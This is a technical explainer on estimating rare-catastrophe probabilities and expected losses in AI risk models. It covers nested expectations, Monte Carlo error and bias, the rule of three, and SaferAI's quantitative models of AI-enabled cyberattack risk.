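# Estimating the probability and expected cost of rare catastrophes in AI risk models

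## What a nested expectation is and why rare events are hard to count

A risk model is a probabilistic model of how harm comes about. It converts uncertain inputs into a probability of catastrophe or an expected loss. Engineers and banks have long used such models, and people who study AI risk now build them too, with inputs such as the number of people who would attempt an attack with an AI model's help, or how often the AI model misbehaves. The risk model is separate from the AI model and may be just a spreadsheet with probability distributions in its cells.

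Rare catastrophes are hard to estimate for two reasons. If the inputs are uncertain, an analyst could report several averages, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. The obvious way to estimate the probability, simulating many times and counting the catastrophes, also mostly produces zeros because the event is rare.

### Averages over two kinds of uncertainty

The expectation of an uncertain quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10 million, although the actual loss will be either zero or $10 billion. A conditional expectation, written E[X|Y], is the average of X with another quantity Y held fixed. Its value depends on Y, so if Y is uncertain, E[X|Y] is also uncertain and has its own average and percentiles.

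In a risk model, Y usually stands for inputs that nobody knows and X for what happens once they are fixed. Engineers call the uncertainty about the inputs epistemic and the chance variation in outcomes aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The two usually occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building, where the gusts are aleatory but the statistics that describe them are estimated from a limited record and would become more precise with more years of measurement. The usual symbol for the unknown inputs is θ.

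Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made much the same distinction in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They used "frequency" to mean how often something would happen over repeated trials, and "probability" to mean a state of knowledge. An analyst can then have a probability distribution over a frequency, which is what a risk model with uncertain inputs contains.

### One catastrophe, four answers

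Suppose that at most one catastrophe can happen each year, with probability q, and that it would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows q, but an analyst's central guess is one in a thousand, with a good chance of being off by a factor of ten in either direction. Specifically, log₁₀ q has a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, with q capped at 1 because it is a probability. Here θ is q. The analyst's uncertainty about q is epistemic, and the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens in a given year, for a given q, is aleatory.

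How bad is this risk? At least four numbers could pass for an answer.

| Quantity | In symbols (L is the year's loss) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the median q | E[L given q = 0.001] | $10 million |
| Expected loss over all q | E[L] | about $121 million |
| Probability that the loss exceeds $1 billion | P(L > $1 billion) | about 1.2% |
| Probability that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion | P(E[L given q] > $1 billion) | about 2.3% |

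For any fixed q, the expected loss is q times $10 billion, so the median value, 0.001, gives $10 million. The expected loss over all q depends on the average of q, which is far above the median because the distribution has a long right tail. Without the cap, the average would be 0.001 × exp((ln 10)²/2), or about 0.0142. The cap lowers it to 0.0121, so the expected loss is $121 million, about twelve times the figure at the median.

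The other two rows are easy to confuse because both are exceedance probabilities, meaning probabilities that a quantity is above a stated threshold, but the quantities differ. The loss itself is either zero or $10 billion, so it exceeds $1 billion whenever there is a catastrophe, and the chance of that next year is the average of q, 1.2%. The expected loss exceeds $1 billion when q is above 0.1, which would mean catastrophes come more often than once a decade. The analyst's degree of belief that q is that high is 2.3%, because 0.1 is two standard deviations above the centre of the analyst's distribution and a normal variable lands beyond that point 2.3% of the time.

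Most of the $121 million expected loss comes from values of q that the analyst considers very unlikely and has probably thought about least. Values above 0.1 make up 2.3% of the distribution but contribute about 55% of the loss. Values at the cap, where catastrophe is certain every year, have a probability of just over one in a thousand and contribute 11%. An analyst who forgot the cap would report an expected loss of $142 million.

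This also happens outside invented examples. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If those four numbers are exact, the probability of failure is 0.27%. If each of them instead varies with a standard deviation of a fifth of its value, the average probability of failure rises to 2.2%, about eight times as high, and the 95% interval for that probability runs from roughly two in a hundred million to 16%.

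Kaplan and Garrick thought that no single number could express all this. They objected that if risk is just probability times consequence, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same risk. A certain loss of $121 million every year would have the same expected loss as the example, even though the two situations are clearly different.

### Counting events that hardly ever happen

The example can be solved by hand, but a realistic risk model may have dozens of inputs and no formula for the answer, so analysts simulate it. The simplest method, crude Monte Carlo, draws the inputs at random, draws an outcome given those inputs, and records whether the catastrophe occurred. After N repetitions, the estimate of the probability p is the number of catastrophes divided by N.

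An estimate of this kind can be wrong in two ways. First, it varies from one batch of simulations to the next. The standard error measures this scatter as the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined batches. Second, the estimator's average value can differ from the true value. This difference is called bias, and a larger sample does not necessarily reduce it, just as weighing a parcel ten times does not correct a scale that reads heavy. Crude Monte Carlo has no bias when it estimates a plain probability, so its error is all scatter. Beck and Zuev (2015) derive the size of that scatter in *Rare Event Simulation*.

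Each round yields a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Such a variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent rounds also has mean p, and its variance is N times smaller, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a small p what matters is the relative error r, the standard error divided by the quantity itself:

r = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Solving for N gives the number of rounds needed:

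N ≈ 1/(p r²)

Np is the number of catastrophes the analyst can expect to see, so the formula shows how many are needed for a given accuracy. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed catastrophes, however rare they are, and 5% takes 400. In the example, where p = 0.0121, reaching 10% takes about 8,300 simulated years, which a computer can run quickly. If the probability is one in a million, the same accuracy takes 100 million rounds. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a paper on failures of wireless links, calculates that it takes 1.54 trillion samples to be 95% sure of landing within 5% of a probability of one in a billion.

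*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for using relative error by showing what happens when N is too small. Suppose p is one in a million and we run 10,000 rounds. About 99 times in 100, no catastrophe appears and the estimate is zero. The absolute error is only 0.000001, but the estimate is useless for judging how likely the catastrophe is. The analyst will also report a standard error of zero, because the usual formula computes it from the sample. The other 1 time in 100, a single catastrophe appears and the estimate is a hundred times too high.

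One advantage of crude Monte Carlo, which Beck and Zuev stress, is that its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on the shape of the set of inputs that lead to disaster. Faster methods give up some of that robustness. According to *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, the best of them can make the required sample grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, while crude Monte Carlo needs a sample that grows with 1/p.

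Sometimes the trials happen in the real world and we can't run more of them. Even so, n independent trials without an event put an upper limit on the event's probability p. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

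Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated that these records were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. In the running example, thirty quiet years would leave an upper bound of about 10% on q, the level at which the expected loss reaches $1 billion. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 quiet years, with q unchanged throughout.

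Treating an upper bound as an estimate can overstate the risk, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. They instead started from a distribution centred on the old agent's risk, updated it on the 167 patients, and got an average risk of 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the bound. They acknowledge that this answer depends heavily on the starting distribution, but they also show that supposedly neutral starting distributions give very different answers from one another when the count is zero.

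Their second case concerns Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance of just under 2% that she had the disorder. Using the average of their distribution for that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious bound made the disease look about a third as likely. Winkler and colleagues argue that the average of the uncertain rate is the right figure to use for the probability of a single event. By the same reasoning, the probability of a catastrophe next year in the running example is the average, 1.2%, rather than the median, 0.1%.

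### When two averages need two loops

The reason the average is the right figure is an identity called the tower property:

E[E[X|Y]] = E[X]

Averaging X within each value of Y, then averaging those results over Y, gives the overall average of X. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, use this equality to show that the average of an uncertain failure probability is the overall probability of failure.

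This simplifies simulation. To estimate the expected loss over all q, an analyst can draw one value of q, simulate one year with it, record the loss, repeat with a new q each time, and average the losses. One year gives a very poor estimate of the expected loss at that particular q, but the errors cancel in the final average. Beck and Zuev treat uncertain parameters this way, adding them to the list of random inputs and running a single loop. To estimate the probability that the loss exceeds $1 billion, the analyst records a 1 when it does and a 0 when it doesn't, instead of the loss itself. The expected loss at the median requires no averaging over q.

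The probability that the *expected* loss exceeds $1 billion is different. Let H(x) be a step function, equal to 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise. The quantity is then

E[H(E[L|q] − $1 billion)]

and the step sits between the two averages. Suppose the analyst tries the single loop anyway. When q is 0.05 the expected loss is $500 million, safely below the threshold, yet one simulated year in twenty brings a $10 billion loss and counts as above it. When q is 0.2 the expected loss is $2 billion, and four years in five count as below. These errors don't cancel. The single loop settles on 1.2%, the probability that the loss exceeds $1 billion, and running it for longer only pins down that wrong answer more precisely. What the analyst needs is an outer loop that draws values of q and, for each of them, an inner loop that simulates enough years to tell on which side of the threshold the expected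 loss lies.

The general form of such a quantity, the nested expectation, is

E[f(E[X|Y])]

or, as *MiniMMD* (2026) describes it, an average within a scenario inside an average across scenarios. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, give the test for whether the nesting is real. If f is linear, so that it only rescales or shifts its argument, it can move inside the inner average, the tower property applies and one loop is enough. If f bends or jumps, it generally can't. Percentiles of the expected loss fail the test too, since finding one means asking how often the expected loss falls below each candidate value. Agrell and Dahl note that upper percentiles of the failure probability are typically what engineers want.

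There are exceptions that can save a lot of computing. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if Y can take only a handful of values, the analyst can run a separate ordinary simulation for each. Whole-number powers are also an exception, because the square of an average equals the average of the product of two independent draws. In the running example, the average of q² is the probability that two given years both bring a catastrophe, which is about 0.35%. A single loop can estimate it by drawing q once per pass and simulating two years with that value. Squaring the average q of 1.2% would give 0.015%, which is too low by a factor of 24 because both years share the same unknown q.

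Y does not have to be epistemic. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a clinic that treats a patient only if the simulated chance of success passes a threshold. The clinic wants to know how many patients it will treat, so Y is the patient. *Multilevel Nested Simulation for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Giles and Haji-Ali, 2018) gives an example from finance, where Y is the state of the market a short time ahead and X is the amount by which a portfolio's eventual loss exceeds a threshold. The problem is to estimate how likely the market is to reach a state where the expected value of X is positive.

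In the running example, the inner average needs no simulation because the expected loss at a given q is q times $10 billion. If a risk model has no formula for its inner average, we must estimate that average from a finite number of draws, which introduces a bias. According to Giles and Haji-Ali, the computation needed for an error of size ε grows as 1/ε³ with plain two-loop simulation, compared with 1/ε² for a single loop.

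## What current AI risk models compute and which number a decision needs

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published AI risk models that need no inner loop, because their inner average has a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Once the inputs are fixed, the expected loss in a year is a product of four factors:

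expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The simulation only has to vary the inputs, so the risk models take little compute to run. This also limits the questions we can answer with them.

### From expert guesses to a yearly loss

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues most fully document a scenario in which ransomware gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt their files and demand payment. The report estimates that, without help from AI, 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts per year, and that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of succeeding and does $0.8 million of damage if it does. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

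The inputs are rough. To count the gangs, the report starts from about 700 groups and individuals who attack with rented ransomware and assumes that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. It then assumes 40% of those gangs go after companies this small, 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. The result is about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

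SaferAI's method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors and attack steps, and estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They then pick benchmarks that measure relevant AI abilities. The cyber report uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Next, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Finally, the modellers combine the estimates in a simulation.

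For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between them. The modellers fit a probability distribution to these answers. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use the PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If the most likely value is m, the mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, which can be well above m. For example, if m is 10 and the 95th percentile is 40, then b is more than 40, so the mean is above 13 even if a is zero.

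Logic gates combine the attack steps. If an attack needs every step to work, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, so two steps that each work half the time succeed together 25% of the time. If any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate takes 1 minus the probability that they all fail, which gives 75% for two routes that each work half the time. A CHOICE gate covers routes that exclude each other, such as sending stolen data over the network or having an insider carry it out on a USB stick. Murray and colleagues leave out the usual extra term for routes nobody thought of, to keep this first version simple.

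Each simulation run picks one expert at random and draws all the inputs from that expert's distributions, so a pessimist's estimates are combined only with each other. Suppose one expert puts each of three factors at 1 and another puts each at 10. Using the same expert for all three factors gives a product of either 1 or 1,000, with an average of about 500. Picking an expert separately for each factor lowers the average to 5.5³, or about 166, because it mixes high estimates with low ones.

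### What the single loop leaves out

Each pass produces one value of the expected loss given the inputs, E[L|θ]. The distribution of these values over many passes shows how unsure the experts are about the expected loss. It doesn't show how much the loss itself would vary from year to year.

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these quantities they want to estimate. In the abstract, they say the method supports claims about the probability that annual cyber damages exceed some amount, which is P(L > t) for a threshold t. In the introduction, their example is being 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is a claim about P(E[L|θ] > t). Their simulation produces only the second of these probabilities.

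For the ransomware scenario, the difference hardly matters. If 128 successes are expected and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the yearly count is about √128, or 11. The actual number will therefore usually be within 18% of the expected one, a much smaller range than the experts' uncertainty. But for a catastrophe expected once a century, the loss is zero in almost every year and enormous in the rest, and a distribution of expected losses shows neither the zeros nor the enormous losses.

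Murray and colleagues mention two-level Monte Carlo, with an outer and an inner loop, as a possible extension but leave it out for simplicity. A single loop that draws one random outcome in each pass would fill part of this gap with less computation, because it is enough to estimate P(L > t), the probability that the loss L exceeds a threshold t.

A more serious problem is that the experts' ranges cover only uncertainty about averages. A range of $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery costs describes what the average attack might cost, and some attacks could cost far more. The expected loss would still be right if the experts knew the true average, which already includes the rare huge losses. But Murray and colleagues point out in the cyber report that people find it hard to allow for extreme events intuitively. The method paper concludes that the estimate of total risk is probably too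 low when losses are fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the average. The PERT distribution can't correct for this, because no draw can exceed its maximum. Both papers recommend modelling the tails separately.

### The cyber results and their spread

The cyber report gives detailed results for the ransomware scenario, both with the best AI models of October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that can solve all the benchmark tasks. The inputs come from five "simulated experts", which are instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles in their prompts.

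| Simulated quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs, October 2025 AI | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Probability of success, October 2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Expected yearly loss, October 2025 AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Expected yearly loss, benchmarks solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI models of October 2025, the 95th percentile of the expected loss is about 200 times the 5th. An accurate summary of this scenario would therefore be a range, from ten million to two billion dollars a year.

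The $103 million in the table isn't comparable with the $102 million for a world without AI, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million is a product of best guesses. These methods can give very different results. For the success probability, multiplying the most likely values of the nine uncertain attack steps gives about 11%, but the simulated distribution of the product peaks at 1.6%. Murray and colleagues label the $102 million as a simple multiplication and warn that combining most likely values directly is statistically unsound.

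For a fair comparison, they divide the mean risk with AI by the mean risk without it. By this measure, the AI models of October 2025 increase the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduce it in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained the reductions partly by saying that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than those they were shown for the world without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the central guess stays the same, so some of the apparent reduction may just be due to overconfidence.

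SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios and attack steps are more useful.

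### Networks, bands and an unfinished agenda

SaferAI's risk models follow an attack from start to finish and estimate the loss in dollars. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Jackson and other co-authors that instead estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold a regulator cares about. The threshold is set in advance, and if it is crossed, a developer might have to pause deployment or undergo an audit. The proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but the threshold proposal covers the wider system, including defences.

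This approach needs many more inputs. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, while an OR gate with ten routes needs ten. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a framework that Wisakanto and co-authors introduced in 2025, requires less precision. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the result in bands for likelihood and severity. According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. The bands span orders of magnitude and feed into a ten-level risk matrix.

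Bands show the uncertainty better than a figure like $103 million when nobody knows the inputs to within a factor of ten, but they are harder to calculate with. If a likelihood band and a severity band each span a factor of ten, the expected loss could fall anywhere within a factor of a hundred. That may be enough to decide which risk to study next, but not to tell whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth its cost.

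Jackson and colleagues also report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such methods still lack. The participants didn't agree on which structure suits which risk, or on how much detail is worthwhile. Many doubted that more detail helps when the data are poor, since a complicated risk model can look precise even when its output depends heavily on weak assumptions. Most current risk models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although both change from month to month.

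The hardest problem they discussed was validation. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened. Sensitivity analysis can show which inputs matter most, and experts can check individual components, but neither shows that the final probability is right. Using AI models as simulated experts adds circularity, because they are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

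Participants broadly agreed that the field should use several risk models rather than look for a single best one. If models with different assumptions rank safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker can rely on the ranking even if their dollar estimates differ. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models' outputs, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but AI risk models don't yet have a record of predictions to judge them by.

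The workshop also raised the point that a set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk than to an estimate of it. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high or that one safeguard works better than another, but not that an AI system is safe enough to release.

### Four targets and the decisions they suit

| Target | A decision it suits | Simulation needed |
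|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | One loop |
| Probability that the loss exceeds a threshold | Whether large losses are rare enough to accept | One loop, with a random outcome in each pass |
| Probability that the expected loss exceeds a threshold | Whether the evidence is strong enough to say that a limit on expected loss is met | One loop if the expected loss has a formula, otherwise two |
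| Average loss in the worst cases | How much money or emergency capacity to hold in reserve | One loop, with a random outcome in each pass |

Expected loss is useful for comparing costs and benefits. If a safeguard halves the success probability in the ransomware scenario and changes nothing else, it halves the expected loss, and a company or government can compare that saving with the safeguard's price. Expected losses can also be added across scenarios, even if the scenarios are related. Medians and 95th percentiles generally can't, so adding up the nine 95th percentiles in SaferAI's report wouldn't give a 95th percentile for all cybercrime.

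A rare disaster and a steady series of small losses can have the same expected loss, so safety rules often limit how frequently a specified disaster may happen. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

AI law is less specific. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risk that their technology could contribute to a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This threshold is on the size of the loss, so the natural number to calculate is the probability of exceeding it. But the summary gives no maximum probability, and without one a calculated figure can't settle whether the risk is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice for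 general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, it doesn't define those methods, which in practice leaves companies much of the choice of what to estimate.

In the ransomware scenario, a $1 billion limit on the expected yearly loss could apply, while the same limit on the damage from a single attack almost certainly wouldn't. The 95th percentile of the expected yearly loss is $1.75 billion, so the simulated experts' estimates imply a more than 5% chance that the expected loss is above $1 billion. The average successful attack, however, costs only one or two million dollars.

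The last target in the table comes from banking. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies it to companies that use AI in part of a larger process, such as a warehouse that replaces human pickers with AI-driven robots. Value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that a company will stay within 95% of the time. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 5% of cases. In the running example, a $10 billion catastrophe has a 1.2% chance of happening each year, so it falls entirely within the 5% that value at risk excludes. Value at risk is therefore zero, which would badly mislead someone deciding how much to hold in reserve. Expected shortfall is $2.4 billion.

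### Median or mean

Uncertain inputs produce a distribution of expected losses, and anyone who wants a single number has to choose between the median and the mean. The choice matters a great deal in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, where the mean was above the 75th percentile when human experts supplied the inputs.

The argument for the median is that extreme answers have little effect on it. Suppose eight experts put the expected loss at $100 million and a ninth puts it at $10 billion. The median is $100 million, while the mean is $1.2 billion, nearly all of which comes from the ninth expert's estimate. Murray and colleagues show a group of experts the medians of its first-round estimates so that outliers don't dominate the discussion. In the final simulation, they weight every expert equally, so the overall mean is the average of the experts' means.

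For most decisions, the mean is still the better choice. If there is a one-in-nine chance that the ninth expert is right, the expected loss is $1.2 billion, and a government that plans for $100 million will spend too little on prevention. If the ninth expert seems less credible than the others, the analyst can say so and reduce that expert's weight. A weight of 1% lowers the mean to $199 million. The median would stay at $100 million even if the ninth expert had said $10 trillion.

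The median is still useful because, unlike the mean, it shows what the risk looks like if the inputs are near the middle of their range. A median far below the mean is a sign that most of the expected loss comes from a small set of pessimistic inputs. Research that could rule those inputs in or out would then be especially valuable. Reporting the mean with several percentiles lets readers see when this is the case.

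Suppose a regulator requires the probability of a catastrophe to be below 1% a year. In the running example, the median probability is 0.1%, which passes, and the mean is 1.2%, which fails. The regulator could instead require the analyst to be 95% sure that the probability is below 1%. The example would fail that requirement too, because the analyst is only 84% sure.

The last version of the rule is a nested expectation. If a risk model has no formula for the inner probability, the analyst would have to simulate many years for every draw of the inputs. Estimating a probability near the 1% limit with a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000 simulated years per draw, so 1,000 draws would take about 10 million.

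## Simulating in two loops and controlling the bias

When the inner average has no formula, the analyst has to simulate both loops. The program is short, but noise in the inner averages biases the final estimate, and adding outer draws doesn't remove that bias.

### The algorithm and a test case

To estimate the probability that E[X|Y] exceeds a threshold t, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Draw M values of the uncertain inputs Y.
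2. For each value, draw N outcomes X and average them.
3. Report the share of the M averages that exceed t.

For other nested expectations, step 3 applies the function f to each average and takes the mean of the results. Either way, the simulation requires M × N inner draws.

The problem appears in a test case with a known answer. Y has a standard normal distribution, and X, given Y, is normal with mean Y and standard deviation 10. Y could be the expected yearly loss in some unit, and X the loss in one simulated year. The target is the probability that E[X|Y] exceeds 3. Since E[X|Y] = Y, that probability is 0.00135.

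Suppose the analyst doesn't know that E[X|Y] = Y and runs both loops. Given Y, each inner average is an unbiased estimate of Y with variance 100/N. Across the outer draws, the inner averages therefore have variance 1 + 100/N, while Y has variance 1. As M grows, the estimate converges to the probability that a normal variable with this larger variance exceeds 3.

| Inner samples N | Two-loop estimate settles on | Multiple of the true value |
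|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 283 |
| 100 | 0.0170 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.00142 | 1.05 |

The estimates are too high because the threshold is in the tail. With N = 100, the noise in each inner average has a standard deviation of 1. When Y = 2, the inner average has a 16% chance of landing above the threshold of 3, and when Y = 4, it has a 16% chance of landing below it. But values of Y near 2 are about 400 times as common as values near 4, so false exceedances far outnumber misses.

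Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, expect an upward bias for most large-loss probabilities, because inner noise widens the distribution without moving its mean. The running example was an exception, since simulating one year per value of q gave an answer that was too low, 1.2% instead of 2.3%.

With N = 1, the algorithm is the same as the single loop, so its 38% is the probability that the loss exceeds 3, not the probability that the *expected* loss exceeds 3.

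Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2016) proved in *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* that, under a mild condition, no general-purpose method of combining the inner averages is unbiased for every function f. Unbiased estimates are still possible for particular functions, such as the whole-number powers that a single loop can handle.

### How fast the error shrinks

For a threshold probability, Gordy and Juneja proved that the bias is approximately θ/N once N is large, where

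θ = −½ × d/dt [g(t) σ²(t)]

Here g(t) is the density of the true inner average at the threshold, and σ²(t) is the variance of a single inner draw there. This θ is a constant, not the unknown inputs. The proof requires these distributions to be smooth. In the test case, θ is ½ × 100 × 3 × 0.00443, or 0.665. At N = 10,000 the formula gives a bias of 0.000066, close to the actual 0.000067. At N = 100 it gives 0.0066, less than half the actual 0.0156, because the inner noise is then as large as the spread of Y.

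The estimate also has the usual sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/M), so the total error is of order 1/√M + 1/N. To bring both parts down to a size ε, M must grow as 1/ε² and N as 1/ε. The total number of inner draws then grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many draws. For a fixed total of k inner draws, the best N grows as k^(1/3) and the best M as k^(2/3). Lee had reached the same result in 1998, according to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020).

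In the test case, reducing the relative sampling error to 10% takes (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²), or about 74,000, outer draws. With N = 10,000 inner draws for each outer draw, that is 740 million inner draws in total. The relative bias is 5%, which brings the root-mean-square error to about 11%.

The same budget gives much worse results if it is divided badly between the loops. An equal split, with about 27,000 draws in each loop, gives a total error of 17%, nearly all of it sampling error. Choosing N = 100 and using the rest of the budget for 7.4 million outer draws gives an estimate of 0.0170 with a standard error of 0.00005. The second mistake is more dangerous because the small standard error makes the estimate look precise when it is more than twelve times too high.

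For rarer events, most of the extra computation comes from the outer loop. If the threshold were 4.75, the true probability would be one in a million. Reducing the sampling error to 10% would then take 100 million outer draws, and keeping the bias near 5% would take about 24,000 inner draws per outer draw, or 2.4 trillion inner draws in total.

The rate at which the bias shrinks depends on the function f. If f is smooth, a small error e in the inner average changes its value by about f′e + ½f″e². The first term averages to zero and the second to ½f″σ²/N, so the bias again shrinks as 1/N. For example, when f is the square, the true average of E[X|Y]² in the test case is 1, but the two-loop estimate converges to 1 + 100/N, which is 2 when N = 100.

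Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proved that the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) is of order 1/M + 1/N² when f is smooth with bounded derivatives. If f may have kinks but its slope is bounded, they guarantee only 1/M + 1/N. The total number of simulations needed to guarantee an error of ε then grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε³. Neither result covers a threshold probability, because f is then a step function, which jumps, so Gordy and Juneja's conditions are needed instead.

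Each further layer of nesting multiplies the computation required by another factor of 1/ε, even for smooth functions. This could matter in a risk model where simulated attackers choose their targets by running simulations of their own.

### Finding the bias by doubling N

The bias is roughly θ/N, so doubling N halves it and changes the estimate by about as much as the bias that remains. In the test case, going from N = 5,000 to N = 10,000 lowers the limiting estimate from 0.00149 to 0.00142, a fall of 0.00007, which equals the remaining bias.

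The analyst can also subtract the estimated bias by taking twice the estimate at N minus the estimate at N/2. At N = 10,000 this gives 0.001348, within 0.2% of the true value. At N = 1,000 the correction changes the estimate from 57% too high to 15% too low. At N = 100 it gives −0.008, which cannot be a probability and so shows that N is too small.

Sampling error can hide the change if the comparison uses two separate runs. With 74,000 outer draws in each, the difference between the runs at N = 5,000 and N = 10,000 has a standard error of 0.0002, three times the change. Gordy and Juneja instead split each inner sample in half and compare the full average with the two half-averages, for the same outer draws. The results then differ only when an average is close to the threshold, and the standard error falls to about 0.00005. That is still too large to measure a 5% bias well, but easily small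 enough to detect the much larger bias at N = 1,000.

In a simulated portfolio of 100 positions with a true loss probability of 1%, the correction reduced the bias from 9% of the true value to −0.3% with 32 inner draws. It also made each outer draw noisier, so reaching the same sampling error would take about 50% more outer draws. In theory, the correction reduces the computation needed to reach an error of ε from order ε⁻³ to order ε^(−8/3).

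### Concentrating inner draws near the threshold

Most of the 740 million draws in the test case are wasted. A few hundred inner draws are enough to show that the average is below 3 when Y is 0, although even 10,000 leave some doubt when Y is 2.9.

Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, give every outer draw a few inner draws and then add more one at a time. Each new inner draw goes where it is most likely to move an average across the threshold. To find that place, they compute an error margin for every outer draw:

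error margin = inner draws so far × distance of the average from t ÷ standard deviation of an inner draw

The outer draw with the smallest margin gets the next inner draw. In a simpler version, the analyst adds inner draws to each outer draw until its margin passes a fixed level. Broadie and colleagues proved that the bias of this version falls roughly as the inverse square of the average number of inner draws. The computation needed to reach an error of ε is then of order ε^(−5/2), ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

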